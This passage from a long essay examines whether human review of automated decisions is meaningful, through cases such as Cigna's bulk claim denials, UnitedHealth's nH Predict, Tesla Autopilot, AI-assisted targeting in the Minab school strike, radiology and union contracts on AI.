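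Elish connected the problem to the promise of augmentation. In a 2016 abstract on the University of Miami School of Law page *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, she described the prevailing claim that robots will work alongside people and that a human in the loop can always overrule them. Such language implies that the person was in charge, so it is natural to hold them responsible when something goes wrong. This could happen to a programmer who clicked "approve" on a destructive command after approving 200 harmless ones. The log would show her consent but not how the earlier clicks had affected her attention.

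In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green extends the criticism to the rules that require human reviewers. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty or controversial systems. A vendor can advertise its algorithm as better than human judgement and, when it causes harm, point out that a human made the final decision.

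The first part of Green's argument is too broad if it means that oversight never works. People classifying birds corrected their AI very well, and experts doing familiar tasks show less automation bias. The second part depends only on the weaker claim that agencies rely on reviewers without checking whether they catch errors. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it.

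Anthropic's experiment with the swapped command is one way to get such evidence. An employer could plant a few known errors among real decisions and count how many its reviewers stop, with safeguards so that none takes effect. It would have to plant them sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. It would also have to test reviewers at their normal workload, since a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors with 48 seconds per decision may catch far fewer with five seconds.

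## Human review in insurance, driving and war

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through one of its systems, according to internal documents that ProPublica described in 2023. Cigna, Tesla and the companies that supply AI to the American military have all answered worries about their machines by saying that a person has the final say. Lawsuits and investigations have since produced much evidence about what those people could actually do.

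### Cigna's bulk denials

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test because his bones ached. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, and one of its medical directors signed a letter saying the test was not "medically necessary". Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so her signature implied that she had considered his case.

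According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors signed such letters without opening the patient's file. The company's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") lists the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness. An algorithm picks out claims that don't match the list, and doctors sign the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

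At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 refusals take about 40 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full-time for those two months. Cigna built the system to avoid that expense. Refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so the company had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so Cigna could save money on these claims only if its doctors hardly looked at them.

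Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, since the review comes after treatment, no one goes without care. The last point is true, but a refused claim still leaves the patient with the bill. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, offered a better defence, saying that the list simply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Patients would lose nothing by the doctor's absence if the list were always right, but it was wrong about van Terheyden. An outside reviewer took his side seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The company expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

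Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna replied that the patients had offered no facts to show "a fraudulent and unlawful scheme" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the suit go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Part of the dispute was over the health plan's statement that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors controlled the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, writing that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

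Drozd was interpreting the plan and has not found that Cigna's doctors did what the patients allege. At this stage, Courthouse News explains, a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible. Drozd also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had never evaluated their claims. Patients will often struggle to show that an algorithm was used, since a refusal letter doesn't reveal how the insurer reached its decision. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that this can be difficult to prove when the insurer denies it. Cigna was still fighting the suit in September 2026.

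### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest of the insurers in these disputes, says its doctors play a much larger role. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private companies to insure older Americans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of patients who leave hospital for a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Its nH Predict tool compares each patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will stay.

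*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The suit, filed in November 2023, alleges that the company used nH Predict's forecasts in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth had promised members human review in its coverage documents, which said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

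UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but can't refuse one. Coordinators who can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. The tool helps staff and families plan for the patient's discharge, and helps coordinators choose when to check whether the patient still needs to be there.

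Even if this is accurate and a doctor makes every refusal, a tool that helps set the dates can still affect who gets refused. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, and nH Predict forecasts 17 days for one and 30 for the other. A coordinator who follows the forecasts will send the first patient's case to a doctor almost two weeks earlier. The doctor may never see the forecast and may judge the case honestly, but only the first patient risks losing coverage on day 17.

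UnitedHealth says its coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement. But Potter, citing the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day forecast, 1 per cent is about four hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an average over many patients, coordinators had more room for exceptions, though anyone who extended one patient's stay would still have had to make up the time on other patients' stays. UnitedHealth Group again denied almost all of the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

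The 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If so, two of every 1,000 people refused appealed, and their results reveal very little about the other 998. The patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, but many others may have had equally strong cases and been too ill or tired to pursue them.

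### Denial rates and appeals

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides more reliable figures and draws on insurers' internal documents. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 the company tested a model that sped up reviews and led to more refusals. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, because a machine that reads the whole file can find good reasons to refuse as well as bad ones. The subcommittee's staff called the numbers troubling whether the cause was software or human discretion.

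Humana, another insurer the staff investigated, also used naviHealth. It tended to use "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", the term the American Medical Association had adopted to emphasise the doctor's role, but an August 2020 policy for outside contractors referred to "Artificial Intelligence". The staff found no evidence of how much Humana used such technology to refuse care.

The government's inspector general for health later examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026) reports that insurers refused 12 per cent of requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed refusals. So out of every 1,000 requests, insurers refused 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of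 these refusals and won about 21, and nobody challenged the other 98. According to the American Hospital Association, naviHealth refused 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent at insurers that handled requests themselves.

These figures can't show that nH Predict caused wrongful refusals, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. They may even help the company's case a little. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6 per cent of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 12.9 per cent in June 2024, so dropping the tool does not seem to have reduced refusals. But on the company's own account, physicians made these refusals without relying on the forecast, and UnitedHealthcare then reversed 99.7 per cent of those that patients appealed. New evidence submitted on appeal may explain some of the reversals, but a doctor's decision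 evidently gave these patients rather little protection.

In February 2025 the judge in the Lokken case, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He kept the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its written promise about who makes decisions. The court then refused to let the company limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a March 2026 order requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool, some from as early as 2017, along with the pay and performance reviews of coordinators and medical directors. Those reviews could help settle whether staff had real freedom to depart from the forecast.

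No court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. She has since extended one of the earlier deadlines, so these dates may be pushed back too.

ArentFox Schiff also mentions California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, one of several state measures meant to curb refusals by AI. Both insurers say they already do what the law's name describes. Such a law will change little if a physician can comply by signing a batch of letters, so regulators would also have to check what she reads and how long she has. In a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley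 asked UnitedHealthcare whether it was still company policy that AI can't make a final refusal. More usefully, they also asked how many of the reviewers were doctors and what the company had done to stop predictions from unduly influencing them.

### Tesla's supervising driver

Tesla has sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The features steer, brake and accelerate, but Tesla says drivers must watch the road, stay ready to take over and remain responsible for the car. Drivers are then watching a machine that usually works, which is close to the job Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

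From May 2021, Tesla's website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), published by California's motor vehicle agency, the DMV. The agency adopted a judge's conclusion that the product names were misleading and broke state law. Liedtke's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license* reports that the judge, Juliet Cox, found that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing for years.

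Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. This objects to the regulator's delay but doesn't show that drivers understood the names. Cox had recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its marketing before it would suspend sales. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla avoided the penalty by changing its marketing. By then Tesla had also renamed the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

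The California case concerned advertising, so it did not establish whether the names made anyone drive less carefully. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, addressed that question more directly in an investigation of Autopilot that closed in April 2024. It identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do, and said the name suggested that the driver was not in control.

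A 2021 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of Tesla owners found that drivers looked away from the road more while Autopilot was on than just after they had switched it off. Looking away does not always cause a crash, and drivers may reasonably relax on an empty motorway. But they may have to intervene at any moment, and a driver who is looking at the screen first has to work out what is happening.

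Tesla did not accept the regulator's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to add more warnings and controls through a software update. The agency later opened a second inquiry into whether the update was enough. Tesla also points to its own figures, which show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it. The comparison is weak because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. An imperfectly supervised Autopilot could still be safer than a tired person driving alone, but even then, Tesla's statement that drivers are responsible would not make them more attentive.

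A test driver for Uber was held to account for this kind of lapse. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Because she failed in her duty to watch the road, this is not a pure case of what Elish called a moral crumple zone, but she was the only one prosecuted, and she had little say over how Uber ran its tests.

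### Project Maven, from Google to Palantir

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone footage. Google said its technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". It decided not to renew the contract, and published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons.

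Google could vouch for the first part of its statement because it knew what its software did, but the second part depended on the customer. An analyst who confirms that a flagged object is a truck has reviewed the image, but an officer may then use that information to attack the truck. Google could not guarantee non-offensive use, just as a company selling office software cannot guarantee that its customers won't dismiss their clerks.

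Other contractors continued the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, went on to supply the Maven Smart System, which does far more than flag images. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven as combining radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified which American unit was best placed to strike each target, and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. A person could still approve the strike, but only after the software had helped find the target, choose the attacker and plan the attack.

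Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The new principles still promise "appropriate" human oversight. Google's circumstances may well have changed, as it said, but this promise is much harder for outsiders to check than the old pledge, which ruled out a type of product they could have noticed Google selling.

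### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was, by press accounts, the first in which the American military used AI to select targets on a large scale. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Newsweek* reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers didn't necessarily have only 86 seconds per target, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war. Still, the technology's appeal was speed. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) quotes a statement that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days.

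On that first morning, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. Michigan Public (2026) cites an official who said an early military assessment found the United States at fault. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation.

According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, investigators found two failures. The United States had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. The building had become a school by 2019, when an analyst flagged changes at the site, but the strike's planners never saw the note, and the systems holding the information were not connected. If this account is right, a careful officer could have studied the target file and still approved the strike, because the file described a naval facility.

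There is less agreement about AI's role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people, and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The findings it describes include overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, so the headline overstates them.

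These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct the file, and other people or machines then relied on it. Before the war, the military had also cut some of the staff whose job was to look for such mistakes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the team working to prevent civilian harm at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. Faster targeting makes it more important to have people checking the underlying information.

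Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September. The denial could be correct in a narrow sense, since software that accurately displays an outdated record hasn't malfunctioned. But Maven is meant to bring scattered information together, and in this case a crucial piece seems to have been missing from it. Outsiders can't tell from the published accounts whether Palantir, the Pentagon or someone else should have connected the systems.

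Better image recognition would probably not have helped either, because the mistake in Minab was about what the building was used for. A system could recognise a building perfectly without detecting that children had lessons there. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 report cited by Air Force Times. Those figures are a good reason to keep human analysts, though the software may have improved since.

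*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*. Until it does, the detailed explanations come largely from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own part of the process.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

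Just before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over whether a contract should guarantee human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses what it buys. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

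Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they wanted people to stay in control of weapons, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to that. The Pentagon had a fair point that elected governments, not software companies, answer to the public for military decisions. Anthropic's answer was also reasonable, because a customer that doesn't intend to do something gives up little by agreeing in writing not to do it. Unlike Google's 2018 statement, Anthropic's restriction was at least addressed to the customer, the only party able to keep it.

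A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on Minab if an officer approved the target. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. He had no way of checking what the person making that decision had known.

### Absent, rushed or without the facts

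All of these organisations could point to a human being, but the people were in very different positions.

| Case | The person's stated role | What the person seems to have lacked | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | A medical director decides | Time and the patient's file | Suit continues, with no ruling on the facts |
| UnitedHealth | A physician makes every refusal | Disputed; perhaps the coordinators' freedom to depart from the forecast | Suit continues, with trial in late 2027 at the earliest |
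| Tesla | The driver supervises the car | Sustained attention and a clear idea of what the car could do | Tesla has changed its marketing in California |
| Uber | An operator monitors the test car | Attention, and a second operator | Operator convicted in 2023, company not charged |
| Minab | A person makes the final decision | Current information, and perhaps time | Pentagon findings unreleased |

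If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors reviewed cases in name only, without opening the files. They were also rushed, but more time would have made little difference unless they had opened the files. UnitedHealth says its physicians did take part, and the evidence about pressure mostly concerns the coordinators who decide when a case reaches them. A court could find that the physicians judged every case themselves and that the forecast still influenced which patients lost their coverage.

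Unlike Cigna's doctors, the drivers were not rushed, and for long stretches they had nothing to do. Extra time would not have helped them, but a second operator or a car that checks more strictly whether the driver is watching might have. In Minab, the person who approved the strike was probably present but lacked the facts. More time might have helped there, because someone with an hour to spare could have asked for a newer satellite image.

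Planting known errors among real decisions, as Anthropic did with its testers, would expose some of these failures much better than others. Cigna's doctors would presumably have failed such a test by signing the planted refusal along with the other 49 in the batch. An officer reviewing targets might pass every test, catching each error visible in the file, and still approve an attack on a school that the file listed as a naval facility. Finding that kind of mistake takes staff who check whether the file matches what is actually there, and their work doesn't appear anywhere in the approval process.

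The victims also had very different chances of correcting the mistake. Van Terheyden kept appealing until an outside reviewer sided with him, and he got his bill paid. Lokken's family had to pay for his care while they disputed the decision. A driver who notices the hazard has a few seconds to brake. The people in the school had no chance to correct the file, so any check that could have saved them had to happen before the officer saw the target.

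## Where augmentation held and what kept it in place

Radiology is the best-known case of AI that companies sold as an aid to workers and that has so far remained one. A radiologist normally looks at a scan before she signs the report, so her approval means more than that of someone who signs insurance refusals in batches. Radiologists also have more work than they can handle, ten years after a famous researcher said the profession should stop training people. There are other cases in customer support, screenwriting and public transport, where the tools have remained aids for different reasons.

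### Ten years after Hinton's advice

Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He compared radiologists to the coyote who has run off the cliff. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage challenged Hinton.

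In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, 4 per cent more than the year before, and still had record vacancy rates, according to an article by Deena Mousa quoted in Inside Story. Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, though most of that rise is inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at $571,000 for the same year. Official projections cited in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* show employment in radiology growing by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

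Hinton was more accurate about the technology. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits him with foreseeing software that "matches or exceeds" doctors' performance. Some radiologists would dispute that. Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, and that AI in health care is still nearer to that stage. The two views can be reconciled, because a program can beat doctors at spotting one disease in images like those it learned from, then do much worse in a hospital with different machines and patients.

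### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence on what happens when AI takes over part of the work of reading mammograms comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system first scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read only the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains.

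Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers without raising the rate of false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. But a screening programme can also find more cancers by picking up tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore used a harder test in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counting the cancers that screening had missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

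HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 interval cancers against 93. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the new procedure was no worse, and it did.

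The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, from 200 readings per 100 women, at two each, to 112. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so a person stayed in charge, but for most women the software had replaced the second reader. A clinic would need about 79 per cent more scans to give its radiologists as much reading as before.

Jessie Gommers, the lead author, told AJMC that the saving could free radiologists for "other clinical tasks" and shorten patients' waits. That will probably happen in countries short of radiologists, but a hospital in a country with plenty could use the same saving to employ fewer of them.

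The trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. People using AI usually outperform people working without it, even in experiments where AI alone would have done better still.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Jensen Huang has said that predictions like Hinton's caused the shortage of radiologists by putting people off the profession. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* instead reports record interest among medical students. It attributes the shortage to radiologists retiring early, older and sicker patients needing more scans and more complicated ones, and the federal government paying for too few training places.

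The shortage of training places protects the people already in the profession. If software saves each radiologist an hour a day, the hour goes first to patients who are already waiting. Support staff don't have this protection, because nobody limits how many people can learn to answer a support line.

Rising demand can explain why hospitals want so many radiologists. But a shortage should make hospitals more willing to let software read the simpler scans alone, and rules better explain why they don't. Inside Story notes that regulators and health insurers sometimes insist on a human radiologist because people don't trust the AI. If an insurer pays only for a doctor's reading, a hospital that removes the doctor loses the fee. Dark Daily's *Radiologist Vacancies Remain High, Despite AI Advancements* adds that worries about liability slow adoption. A hospital that let software clear a patient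 alone would have no radiologist to answer for a missed tumour.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. They advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss ambiguous results with them and carry out procedures such as biopsies. This makes radiologists harder to replace entirely, but unless patient numbers grew, a hospital could still combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs, as the shop could with its clerks.

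The rules on payment and liability require a doctor to sign the report, while growing demand and the limited number of trainees keep radiologists in work. If imaging stopped growing, the rules would still require a signature, but one radiologist with good software might be able to sign many more reports.

### Support agents who could ignore the suggestions

Customer-support staff had less protection, yet they were the subjects of one of the most encouraging studies of AI at work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a business software company. An AI assistant read each agent's chat with the customer and suggested replies that only the agent could see. The agent could use, change or ignore them. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the economists could compare agents who had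 it with those who were still waiting for it.

On average, agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled and least experienced agents resolved about 30 per cent more. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

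The economists think novices gained most because the software had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their habits. The novices also seem to have learned from the software, since agents who had been using it still did better during outages than they had before they got it. That is close to what Engelbart wanted, and it is a counterexample to Bainbridge's worry that people who work with automation lose their skills. These agents kept their skills because they still handled every conversation themselves.

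The economists measured what each agent produced, not how many agents the company came to need, so the study doesn't show what the company later did about staffing. If customers had brought the same number of problems, a 15 per cent gain would have meant the company needed about 13 per cent fewer agents. New agents who become competent in two months are also cheaper to replace, which could weaken the position of experienced ones. The best agents had in effect trained the software through their transcripts, without extra pay, and those transcripts could also help a later version answer customers by itself.

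The tool remained an assistant partly because the company introduced it mostly in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when few companies would have trusted a language model to talk to customers unsupervised. By 2025 Salesforce trusted its AI agents with half of its support conversations, and call-centre employment has since shrunk worldwide. Nothing in the tool's design would have stopped the company from removing the person once the suggestions were good enough to send.

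### What unions have put in writing

Fox and Shorey argue that talk of collaboration means little unless workers can enforce it, and they point to union contracts as the model. Those contracts differ a good deal in what they require of employers.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won its first terms on AI after a strike in 2023. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer and may not force writers to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. DLA Piper (2023) adds that the guild can challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI. Another term removed a reason to replace writers, because material written by AI doesn't count as a script the writer is adapting. A studio therefore can't generate a first draft and pay a writer only the lower fee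 for a rewrite.

The guild's new contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and also requires studios to tell the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, which is much weaker than a right to refuse. Still, the older terms survived a round of bargaining in which the studios could have tried to remove them.

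The guild can take a studio to arbitration, and the 2026 deal added arbitrators in Los Angeles and New York. After members ratified it, Tom Fontana, president of the guild's eastern branch, said the unions would turn to "the core work of enforcing" the contract (WGA). But these terms apply to the writers a studio hires and can't make it commission another series. In its summary, the guild attributes the loss of jobs to a contraction in the industry, without blaming AI.

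Pennsylvania's agreement covers government offices, where managers can't move production abroad or cancel the season. In January 2024 the state began a trial of ChatGPT with 175 employees. Steve Catanese, president of Service Employees International Union Local 668 (Fox and Shorey call it Local 688), approached officials because he feared for his members' jobs. In March 2025 Governor Josh Shapiro published a letter of commitments, and the state signed a binding side agreement with the union, according to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*.

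Shapiro wrote in his letter that the state was not introducing AI "with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI", a statement of intent like many that companies make. The side agreement is more specific. It requires human workers to "oversee, review, and guide" what generative AI produces, and it created a group in which the union and managers discuss the technology. Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who advised the union, add in *Bargaining Victory* that the agreement requires people to be involved at every step, defines a public worker as a person and AI as a tool, and has no end date.

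By August 2026, more than 3,000 state employees were using AI tools, and the state said it had eliminated no jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). People in the original trial estimated that ChatGPT saved them 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of their working time. If all 3,000 users saved as much, the state would gain the equivalent of 600 full-time workers. That estimate is probably too high, because people are poor judges of the time they save and many current users do simple tasks such as scanning documents. But none of the terms Miller and Conti-Cook list would stop the state from leaving 600 vacancies unfilled.

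The promise of review is also hard to enforce. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked The Philadelphia Inquirer whether the reviewers get enough training to spot "subtle or nonobvious errors". Catanese said of the protection he won, "Is it fully guaranteed forever? No", but he pointed out that almost no other public servants in the country have any such protection.

Harvard University's *MOU Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently the university's own proposal in negotiations with a union, would be a weaker agreement than Pennsylvania's. In it, Harvard rejects the union's language on AI and keeps the right to use the technology "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns in a committee. Pennsylvania's workers have a committee too, but they can also hold the state to its commitments when discussion fails.

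### The bus drivers' veto

The strongest contract covers bus drivers and mechanics in Columbus, Ohio. The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) between the Central Ohio Transit Authority and Transport Workers Union Local 208 bars the agency from using autonomous vehicles without the union's consent. Even with that consent, a qualified union operator must be on board. The agency may not introduce technology that "directly or indirectly" causes layoffs or pay cuts. It must give any new driving or maintenance jobs to the existing workforce and pay for the training. Disputes go to arbitration.

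The rule requiring an operator on board protects drivers' jobs better than the ban on layoffs does. An agency that may not dismiss drivers can still buy driverless buses and wait for the drivers to retire, as Weinberg's offices did with their clerks. If every bus needs an operator, a driverless one saves no wages, so the agency has a reason to buy it only if it makes the service safer or better. The rule on new jobs would also have helped those clerks, who got very few of the jobs that their offices' computers created.

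The union had a local reason to insist on this. Columbus won a federal grant to test driverless shuttles, and in February 2020 the national road-safety regulator suspended them after one stopped abruptly and injured a passenger, according to TWU's *Public Transit Safety Should Not Be Trusted to Heartless Robots* (2020). The transit agency seems to have accepted the veto with little reluctance. Its spokesman told Axios in *Self-driving buses?* (2024) that it had never seen technology as "a means of replacing our outstanding workforce".

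The veto may hurt passengers, though. If driverless buses became safer than human drivers, or could run at night on routes that lack enough drivers, such a clause would let the 37 transit branches bargaining for similar terms hold them back. The union says it would welcome technology that helps a driver notice pedestrians. In February 2026 one of its officers told local presidents, "We’re not going to stop technology", and described the aim as not losing jobs to it (TWU (2026)).

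The Columbus contract, unlike Pennsylvania's open-ended agreement, expires on 15 December 2026. Keeping its terms will require another negotiation, at a time when autonomous vehicles work much better than they did in 2023.

### What European law will require

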